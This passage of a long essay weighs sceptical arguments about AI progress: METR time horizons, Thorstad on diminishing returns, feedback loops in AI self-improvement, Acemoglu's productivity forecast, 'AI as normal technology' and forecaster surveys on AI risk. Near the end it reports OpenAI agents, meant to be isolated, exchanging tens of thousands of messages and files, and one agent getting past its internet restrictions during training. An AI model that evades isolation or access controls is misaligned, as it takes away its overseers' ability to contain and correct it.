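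This doesn't show that a ceiling is far away. The growth rate of a logistic curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the ceiling reached. Between 30% and 70% of the ceiling, the rate stays within 16% of its maximum, so the middle of an S-curve looks almost like a straight line. The index is also an artificial scale, and the same progress might appear to speed up or slow down on a different one.

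METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days (about 2.9 months) since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months. The difference isn't clear evidence of a slowdown, because the Institute's figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

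A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR ran out of sufficiently long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable and reports only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR does not appear to have published a figure for GPT-6 Astra.

Even the shorter horizons are too uncertain to reveal a fairly close ceiling. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. A logistic curve is 20% below the matching exponential when it reaches a fifth of its ceiling. If the best model's true horizon were 16 hours, an error of that size could therefore hide a ceiling of only 80 hours, or two working weeks. If horizons doubled every four months, exponential growth would pass 80 hours in about nine months, so anyone with long enough test tasks would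 soon be able to detect a ceiling that low.

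## Weak scepticism from diminishing returns and bottlenecks

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) looks for the causes of a slowdown, which a logistic curve can describe without explaining. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies only that they will then improve themselves so quickly that they soon far surpass humans.

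### Thorstad's case for a slowdown

Some advocates of an intelligence explosion imagine a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human. With exponential growth of 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with doubling every two years it takes 20. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

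Thorstad thinks the claim that AI will lead to a singularity needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth isn't enough. For example, a 1960 model extended the hyperbolic growth of world population and arrived at an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as someone fishing in a pond first catches the careless fish near the surface, leaving warier ones deeper down. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. He agrees that machines could master a large body of knowledge more easily than human researchers, and that the burden of learning it all is one reason why human research slows down. But he thinks the main reason is that researchers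 find the easy ideas first, as machines would too.

Bottlenecks also slow progress. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time but can't shorten the rest, the program runs only ten times faster. Better hardware also needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can build those a thousand times faster overnight. Chips face physical limits too. They overheat if too much energy passes through them, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide.

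Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. Thorstad asks anyone who thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent in those years to explain what that would mean.

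This last argument is the weakest, because whether growth is linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiply the odds in a player's favour by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad also invited advocates to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon, published a year later, is a candidate. At a doubling time of four months, it grows eightfold in a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, though there are few data after 2024. The time horizon answers Thorstad's challenge, but it doesn't prove that intelligence keeps pace with its inputs, because better algorithms also contributed to the longer horizons.

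His other reasons make it likely that growth will slow at some point, but they don't establish when. He admits that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. How far AI can advance before progress slows depends on how quickly the good ideas run out.

### Measuring how much harder ideas are to find

Thorstad's main evidence on this comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year.

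Moore's law is the weak sceptics' clearest example of diminishing returns. The density of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but the chip industry came to need 18 times as many researchers to achieve each doubling as it had in the early 1970s. It kept up the pace by hiring more researchers as research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year.

Evidence from a single product could mislead, because an economy might keep growing by inventing new kinds of product while the old ones run out of improvements. Bloom and his colleagues therefore also looked at the United States as a whole. They measured research output by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research, software and other intellectual products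 by the pay of highly educated workers. That number rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. At that rate it halves about every 13 years, the figure Wladawsky-Berger quotes. The economists found similar falls in research productivity for crop seeds, cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the firms they examined. The abstract of the 2020 version concludes that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look".

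The 13 years reflect the past pace of research and are not a fixed period. Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, however long that takes. The study suggests that productivity may have fallen so quickly in semiconductors because research effort was rising so sharply. If machines did a century's worth of research in one year, they could therefore use up a century's worth of easy ideas in that year.

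Fisher and Severini say that transformationalists would expect research productivity to double, whereas it may be halving. That would count against the idea that research gets easier as technology advances. But an intelligence explosion could happen even if research gets harder, because total progress depends on research productivity multiplied by research effort, and machines might increase effort faster than productivity falls.

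### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Suppose AI systems do the research that improves AI, and let A be the level of the technology. A simple equation for its growth is

dA/dt = c·A^s

Here dA/dt is the speed of improvement, c is a constant and s measures how strongly the current level affects that speed. The time needed to go from A to 2A is proportional to A^(1 − s), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − s) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

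| s | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times the one before | 20.2 years | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | Always one year | 10 years | Exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times the one before | 5.8 years | A reaches infinity after 7.7 years |

No real technology reaches infinity, so with s at 1.2 the equation must fail before the eighth year. Even with s at 0.8, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take only about twenty years. Showing that s is below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but still allows a transformation within one working life.

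To see what determines s, suppose that research productivity is proportional to A^(−b) and machines' research effort is proportional to A^m. The growth rate of A is effort times productivity, so it is proportional to A^(m − b). Multiplying by A gives dA/dt, so s = 1 + m − b. Research productivity falls as A rises if b is greater than zero, but growth still speeds up if m is greater than b.

In the Moore's law figures, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while chip density grew by 35%, so b was roughly 0.19. Each doubling of density cut research productivity by about an eighth, so the next doubling needed about a seventh more research effort to take the same time. If denser chips had increased research effort by more than that, progress would have accelerated even as ideas got harder to find. This condition is much harder to meet for the whole economy. If total factor productivity grows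 by 1.5% a year while research productivity falls by 5.1%, b is 3.4, and research effort has to rise more than tenfold for each doubling of total factor productivity.

Thorstad is right that good ideas become harder to find, but the AI systems looking for them may be improving too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar comparison to define a "reproduction number" for AI. When this number exceeds 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. A system can cross this threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be very fast below it. Rapid progress in 2026 therefore doesn't by itself show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

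### Three worlds

Fisher and Severini distinguish three possible futures by how fast bottlenecks grow relative to innovations. In a stagnation world, bottlenecks grow faster, and each new idea takes more time and effort than the last. In a steady-state world, the two grow at the same rate. In a singularity world, innovations make further innovations easier, so progress is self-reinforcing.

These correspond roughly to s below 1, equal to 1 and above 1. However, "stagnation" is a misleading name for a world where a technology improves a thousandfold in twenty years. The steady state is also puzzling. Moore's law held for decades, but there is no obvious reason why s should be exactly 1, and a value slightly above or below it would eventually push growth away from a constant rate.

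The researchers who improved chips were people, and companies kept hiring more of them. A growing supply of such outside effort can keep the growth rate constant even when s is below 1. A steady-state world can therefore be a stagnation world whose supply of researchers and money keeps rising, and growth slows once that supply stops rising. If machines become the main source of research effort, the outcome depends on how much extra research each improvement in the machines produces.

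Fisher and Severini say that any of the three worlds could be temporary, which fits this account because s can change as a technology develops.

### What Chalmers and Bostrom assumed

Chalmers's argument depends on more intelligent designers producing correspondingly more intelligent machines, generation after generation. Thorstad finds only one piece of evidence for this in Chalmers's paper, a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers suggested that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

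Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, before anybody had found the easy ideas, so it is little evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design machines, because many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but couldn't have done his work. Chalmers had already said that his argument would also work with another self-amplifying ability, such as design skill. Thorstad replies that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. That is fair for early computers, but it doesn't apply to AI systems that write software. His objection to relying on a single early example still stands.

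Bostrom divides "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving a machine, by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement, to get the rate at which intelligence grows. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, s is 1 and growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. That makes s equal to 2, so each doubling of intelligence takes half as long as the one before.

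He supported this assumption by supposing that computer capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and software advances. Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, given the 18-fold rise in researchers. This is Thorstad's best criticism, because the history meant to show falling recalcitrance is evidence that it rose.

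Thorstad considers some of Bostrom's other suggestions plausible but modest, such as speeding up the first working copy of a human brain, running more copies on better hardware or training a machine on the Library of Congress. He accepts that these would help but sees no reason to think they would produce a superintelligence. In his view, others merely restate the hope for superintelligence, such as the idea that one clever insight might be enough or that machines might use their general reasoning to improve themselves.

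Companies can now try that last suggestion, and researchers can measure it. Thorstad shows that Bostrom had no good evidence for an s of 2, but an explosion needs only a value above 1. Thorstad says that advocates haven't met their burden of proof, but he doesn't claim to have proved that s is lower. His verdict is reasonable until somebody measures these quantities in AI research.

### Steps that better software cannot speed up

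A team of AI researchers might spend nine days writing the code for an experiment and one day running it. If an AI system writes the code instantly, the team finishes in one day instead of ten. Making the system better at coding would save no more time, because the experiment still takes a day to run. The research effort supplied by machines then stops rising with their ability, so m falls towards zero, and s falls with it.

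Experiments need computing power, and a laboratory has a limited amount. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other work. A thousand automated researchers who share the same chips may spend most of their time waiting, though they could perhaps choose their experiments better and learn more from each one. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how far labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their findings were inconclusive.

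The computing power used for training may be another bottleneck. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 study Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore help only those with a great deal of computing power. In an extreme version of this idea, a model's capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the efficiency of its algorithms and T is its training computing power. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing. There is another explanation for Gundlach's finding, however. Companies were building ever larger models, so their researchers had good reason to look for improvements that worked at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for other kinds.

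People may also remain a bottleneck if machines can run experiments but can't judge which are worth running. Models also need data, and Fisher and Severini mention "model collapse", in which AI systems that learn mostly from the output of other AI systems produce work that resembles the original human material less and less. But AI may help create some kinds of training data, such as exercises with answers that a computer can check.

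Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to help with some parts of its own development much more than others, which could produce a spurt of growth that soon fades. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other, training will cost about half as much, and the spurt will end there. An acceleration might also be confined to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

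Money can relieve some of these bottlenecks. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. Tom Davidson and colleagues developed a general theory of such connected loops in 2026, and Cunningham and his co-authors apply it. In their version, an acceleration sustains itself when the strengths of the separate loops add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would die out alone, but it would pass the threshold together with economic loops with a combined strength of 0.5. So showing that software alone can't sustain an acceleration doesn't rule one out. The economic loops are slower, however, because they require building factories and data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

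### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports from the same account that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, Claude Code. The amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

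These figures show a large change in how people work, but they are poor measures of research. An eightfold increase in lines of code does not imply an eightfold increase in good ideas, and agents may write more code than the job needs. A more relevant measure compares the decisions of models and human researchers about what to do next in AI research. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This bears on the argument that machines lack research judgement, although choosing well at one step is easier than directing a project for a year. Anthropic also sells the system it is evaluating, and outsiders cannot easily check these numbers.

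Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and his co-authors think is very likely too high. In a METR survey of technical workers elsewhere, the estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. The tools have improved since then, but the staff and survey estimates are based on people's impressions, not on measurements of the time they saved.

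OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose from about $150 in July to about $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presumably expects a return on this spending, but the amount spent doesn't measure how many discoveries result.

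The agents may also be taking the easiest discoveries. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest rises quickly at first and then depends on people with ladders again. Company tests partly fit this picture. Models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging.

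Cunningham and his co-authors tried to combine the evidence in a rough calculation. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both seem to have tripled annually, which suggests that effort must double for each doubling of efficiency to keep progress at the same pace. By this measure, progress is much harder to sustain in AI than in chips, where each doubling required only a seventh more effort. They also estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make the next round of research twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

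To see how close Anthropic has come to the threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI gave researchers no help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold figure is probably too generous. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, but appears to be getting stronger.

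The conclusion is reasonable, but other plausible inputs would reverse it. The 9% is an average and could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it was 19% per point, well above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the same eight points give 9% again. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and his co-authors cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other figures unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Other corrections suggest a weaker loop. Research effort has probably grown faster since companies began using so many agents, which would mean they got less progress per unit of effort. Saving researchers' time also doesn't provide more chips for experiments.

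Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR. They list shortages of data and computing power among the factors that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of these factors overwhelming. They also say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". To reduce the uncertainty, they want AI companies to publish more figures. The most useful would include how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how spending divides between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

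## What sceptics forecast for the economy and for risk, and how it has turned out

AI could change the economy without ever improving itself, by making ordinary work cheaper. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that this would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over the decade to 2034, and probably by less.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The estimate uses a version of Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average saving on them. If haircuts were 1% of the economy and better scissors reduced the cost of a haircut by 10%, productivity would rise by 0.1%.

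To estimate the share of tasks AI would affect, Acemoglu started with a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 classify 19,265 work tasks by how much of each task AI could do. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks made up 20% of the American economy. But companies won't use AI where it costs more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that automation would pay for itself within ten years in 23% of the tasks computer vision could perform. Acemoglu applied that figure to every kind of AI, which he admitted was "not an innocuous step", and multiplied 20% by 23% to get 4.6% of the economy.

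The estimated saving comes from two experiments. Professionals with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster, and customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved problems about 14% faster, which gives an average of 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of exposed work, so a 27% saving on labour reduces the total cost of that work by 14.4%. Taking 4.6% of 14.4% gives 0.66%.

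Acemoglu thought even this was too high, because the experiments covered work that is easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks have a clear measure of success and a simple rule for achieving it. In hard tasks, AI mostly has to learn by copying what people already do. His classifier gave a 98% probability that keeping equipment service records is an easy task, but only about 10% for interviewing people who apply for credit cards. It classed about 73% of exposed work as easy. Nobody had measured the savings on the rest, so he assumed a labour saving of 7%, half the customer service figure, which lowers the total to 0.53%. The 7% is a guess, but it has little effect on the total, which would still be 0.48% if AI saved nothing on hard tasks.

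Acemoglu expected GDP to grow by more than productivity, because companies would also invest more. He put the increase in GDP at 0.93% to 1.16% if the extra investment is modest, and at 1.4% to 1.56% if there is a large investment boom. He pointed out that the extra investment comes out of consumption, so it doesn't make people better off. He expected owners of capital to gain more than workers. In his estimate with hard tasks and an investment boom, GDP rises by 1.4% and the average wage by about 0.8%.

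Some of the growth might be harmful. In an experiment that Acemoglu cites, students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while their friends used it, but they would pay $19 a month to have everyone in their network, themselves included, leave. If AI expanded manipulative businesses of this kind by 2% of GDP, national income would appear to rise by 2% while people became worse off by the equivalent of 0.72%. He calls this calculation very speculative, and it assumes that all revenue from social media, digital advertising and cyberattacks is similar to the revenue from those two apps.

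### Where the larger forecasts come from

Acemoglu's equation shows which assumptions a larger estimate requires. The first four rows of the table are his own estimates, and the last two apply his equation to cases he does not consider.

| Share of the economy affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 4.6% | 14.4% on easy tasks, 3.7% on hard ones | 0.53% |
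| 4.6% | 19.3%, counting an experiment with programmers | 0.89% |
| 6%, if computer vision gets cheaper quickly | 14.4% | About 0.9% |
| 20%, every exposed task | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20%, every exposed task | 28.8%, twice his figure | 5.8% |

In the experiment with programmers, people using GitHub Copilot built a simple web server 55.8% faster. Acemoglu left this result out of his main estimate because the task was unusually well defined and Copilot's training had covered it thoroughly.

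Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise global GDP by 7%. In Acemoglu's main estimate, GDP grows by 1.75 times as much as productivity, so a 7% rise requires a productivity gain of 4%, which falls between the last two rows of the table. A gain that large would require companies to find it profitable to use AI for every exposed task, and the savings to be about 20% instead of 14.4%.

The McKinsey Global Institute forecast an extra 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points of growth a year in advanced economies, which adds up to between 16% and 40% over a decade. Its forecast is higher partly because it included other automation technologies as well as AI. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh considered the arrival of AGI, and in their baseline scenario output doubles in ten years. Even if AI cut the cost of every task in the economy by 14.4%, productivity would rise by only 14.4%,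 so doubling output requires machines that work at a small fraction of the present cost or invent a great deal. Hulten's theorem is a poor guide to such a world because it is an approximation for small changes.

David Hémous (2025), in his published discussion of the article, attributes the wide range of forecasts to uncertainty about how fast the technology will spread and what role AI will play in automation and innovation. Acemoglu leaves out much of that role. He lists four ways AI can raise productivity but estimates only two: taking over tasks and helping people with tasks they still do. He omits improvements to work that machines already do and gives no estimate of the gains from entirely new tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from these four channels to explain why Acemoglu expects so much less from AI than other economists do.

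He also leaves out the possibility that AI will transform science, because he thinks advances on that scale are unlikely within ten years. This helps to explain why his forecast ends there. Over ten years he can use existing measurements of what AI does and assume that nothing revolutionary happens, but over thirty years the result would depend on that assumption. He writes that an approach to something like the singularity "cannot be completely ruled out", and that there is no evidence of it so far.

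The 0.66% is also a narrow forecast. Acemoglu defines it as the gain compared with a world "without the current suite of AI and computer vision advances". His list of exposed tasks allows for new software built on the language models of the time, but not for a different kind of machine. If AI systems in 2030 can do most office work, he could fairly say that his definition excluded them. But the estimate would then not be a forecast of AI's effect by 2034, which is how nearly everyone understood it.

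He was less guarded in his newspaper columns. In 2024 he published "Don't Believe the AI Hype" and then "The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong", in which he treated human misuse of AI as a more immediate risk than superintelligence.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow economic change, which they attribute to slow adoption rather than to weak AI. Their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and argues that AI's large effects will take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the main point that AI benefits and harms people when it is used, not when it is invented, and that many slow steps lie between the two.

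They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with programming in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users learn what the product is good for and start making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and laws adapt, which may lead to extremely personalised software.

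Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes only some of them. A hospital might buy a program that reads scans better than its radiologists but still need years to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and change how it schedules patients. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They think self-improving AI would face the same obstacles, because it can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design.

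Neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should therefore change anybody's mind about their thesis. When interest in their essay rose after the release of GPT-5, which many people found disappointing, they told new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. This is consistent, but it also means that most news about AI can't count against the thesis. They say the thesis is "almost tautological" to people who share their outlook. The claim that there are steps between invention and use is close to a tautology, but the claim that those steps will take decades needs evidence about how quickly people are taking them.

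They don't consider themselves sceptics, and say their view could be taken for scepticism only inside "the Silicon Valley bubble". They don't fit easily into Fisher and Severini's scheme, because they forecast gradual change for the foreseeable future, as a weak sceptic would, but decline to describe the world beyond it. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it was useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict computers.

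Narayanan and Kapoor also think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In 2021 he wrote an essay about what AI would be like by 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about its social impact were mostly wrong, as he has conceded. If this holds in general, strong sceptics have underrated technical forecasts, and transformationalists have been wrong to assume that they can infer what will happen to society from a correct technical forecast.

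AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind AI 2027, disputes both the slow spread of advanced AI and the speed limits on its progress. The two sides disagree partly because people who expect superintelligence imagine AI systems that can do the slow steps of adoption themselves, such as redesigning a hospital's schedule and training its staff. Many speed limits are shortages of skilled people to build products and reorganise work, which AI could ease, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a better model doesn't change the law on liability.

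### The economy in 2026

Two years is too short to test a ten-year forecast directly, especially when the predicted effect is this small. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.06 percentage points to productivity growth each year. If growth would have been 1.5% without AI, it would be 1.56% with it, a difference too small to detect among normal fluctuations.

National figures so far show no sign of an explosion. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument that AI's effects on jobs would be slow. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 reply by Kapoor and Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarises his reasons: GDP growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This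 evidence fits Acemoglu's forecast, but it would also fit a forecast of much larger gains that come late. Acemoglu cites research suggesting that digital technologies can take twenty years to produce gains, because companies first have to reorganise.

The inputs to Acemoglu's equation are easier to check than its result. Adoption has spread quickly. He noted that fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and he thought this was unlikely to change quickly among smaller firms. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, cites a Census question on which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Using AI is less demanding than investing in it, so the two surveys are not directly comparable, but the difference is too large to come only from the wording. If the share kept rising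 by half a point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach 50%, which is slow compared with the progress of the models but fast compared with the adoption of electricity.

Profits have lagged behind use, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

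Programming shows a similar gap between doing a task faster and producing more. Mert Demirer, one of the researchers behind the Copilot experiment, has since studied AI's effect on finished software with Musolff and Yang. MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) that they found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match. This supports Acemoglu's caution about applying the results of short experiments to whole businesses. But a 30% increase in releases is still large, which suggests that his estimates of the savings from AI may be out of date, since the tools in the three experiments he used were built on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

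AI sales are another sign that his forecast may be too low. He puts American GDP at about $28 trillion, so his 0.66% is worth about $185 billion a year. In August 2026, press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion and Anthropic's above $65 billion, a total of more than $105 billion. Their customers presumably expect to gain more than they pay. However, those customers are all over the world, many are still experimenting, and revenue doesn't measure savings. A company that pays Anthropic $1 million for AI and saves $1 million adds to Anthropic's revenue without becoming more productive.

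GDP could also beat Acemoglu's forecast because the largest technology companies are building data centres, which adds to GDP whether or not anybody finds a profitable use for them. He didn't expect businesses to need huge investments to use generative AI, but that judgement excluded spending by its developers. Productivity once the data centres are running will be a better test of his forecast than GDP, but nobody will have that figure for several years.

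The clearest early sign of harm is in employment. In *No Widespread Displacement...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Such a gap can exist even when national unemployment is below 5%, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. It is too early to say whether other workers will be affected later. Companies can stop hiring beginners much faster than they can reorganise the work of experienced staff, so the gap might widen as AI improves. It might also close if students choose other careers, or if part of it has other causes.

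This evidence doesn't settle whether AI's effects will take years or decades. Forecasts of mass unemployment by now were wrong, as were forecasts that businesses would ignore AI. Acemoglu could still be right about 2034, but his estimate is low enough that the gains from AI would exceed it if companies used AI for a tenth of their work and saved only 7% on that work.

### How stance affects forecasts of risk

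*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports a Forecasting Research Institute study of 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the probability at 20%. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%. The participants then worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds.

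Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the twenty-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. Their disagreement was therefore not mainly about the next few years, and both groups could see the same events until 2030 and keep most of their original opinions.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years by causing extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. This question covers more kinds of harm than the first, so the longer period doesn't fully explain the sceptics' rise from 0.12% to 30%. But the rise suggests that many of them doubted the speed of change more than its danger. The sceptics also made a thousand-year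 forecast, which a strong sceptic in Fisher and Severini's sense would have refused to make.

The study had only 22 participants, too few to show what sceptics in general believe, and its two groups differed in background as well as opinion. The superforecasters had better track records, but on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. The experts knew more about AI, but people who worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers.

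The Institute later asked a panel about AGI itself. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date than the experts, so the views of the sceptical superforecasters in the earlier study don't show how superforecasters in general see the pace of AI.

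These dates may be too late. The Institute says in another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Cautious forecasts can be wrong too, which should worry people who treat the later of two forecasts as the safer one. However, the experts' mistake was about test scores, and those who expect AI to master tests quickly but change the economy slowly have so far been right about both.

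AI is far ahead of trained people in chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it never will be in two other areas. One is forecasting geopolitical events, where they think a good team with simple tools already gets close to the limit of what anyone could know. The other is persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so this result doesn't contradict the second prediction as worded. But Narayanan and Kapoor based that prediction on the view that human limits in persuasion are not severe, and a nearly threefold advantage over professionals is evidence against that view.

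Their view of safety has fared worse. In the 2025 guide they wrote that people could keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In the July 2026 attack that METR investigated, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. On 20 September an agent got past the restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI had as much expertise and money as anyone, and its controls still failed twice in three months. These may have been ordinary engineering failures, which better engineering might prevent.

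### What each side wants governments to do

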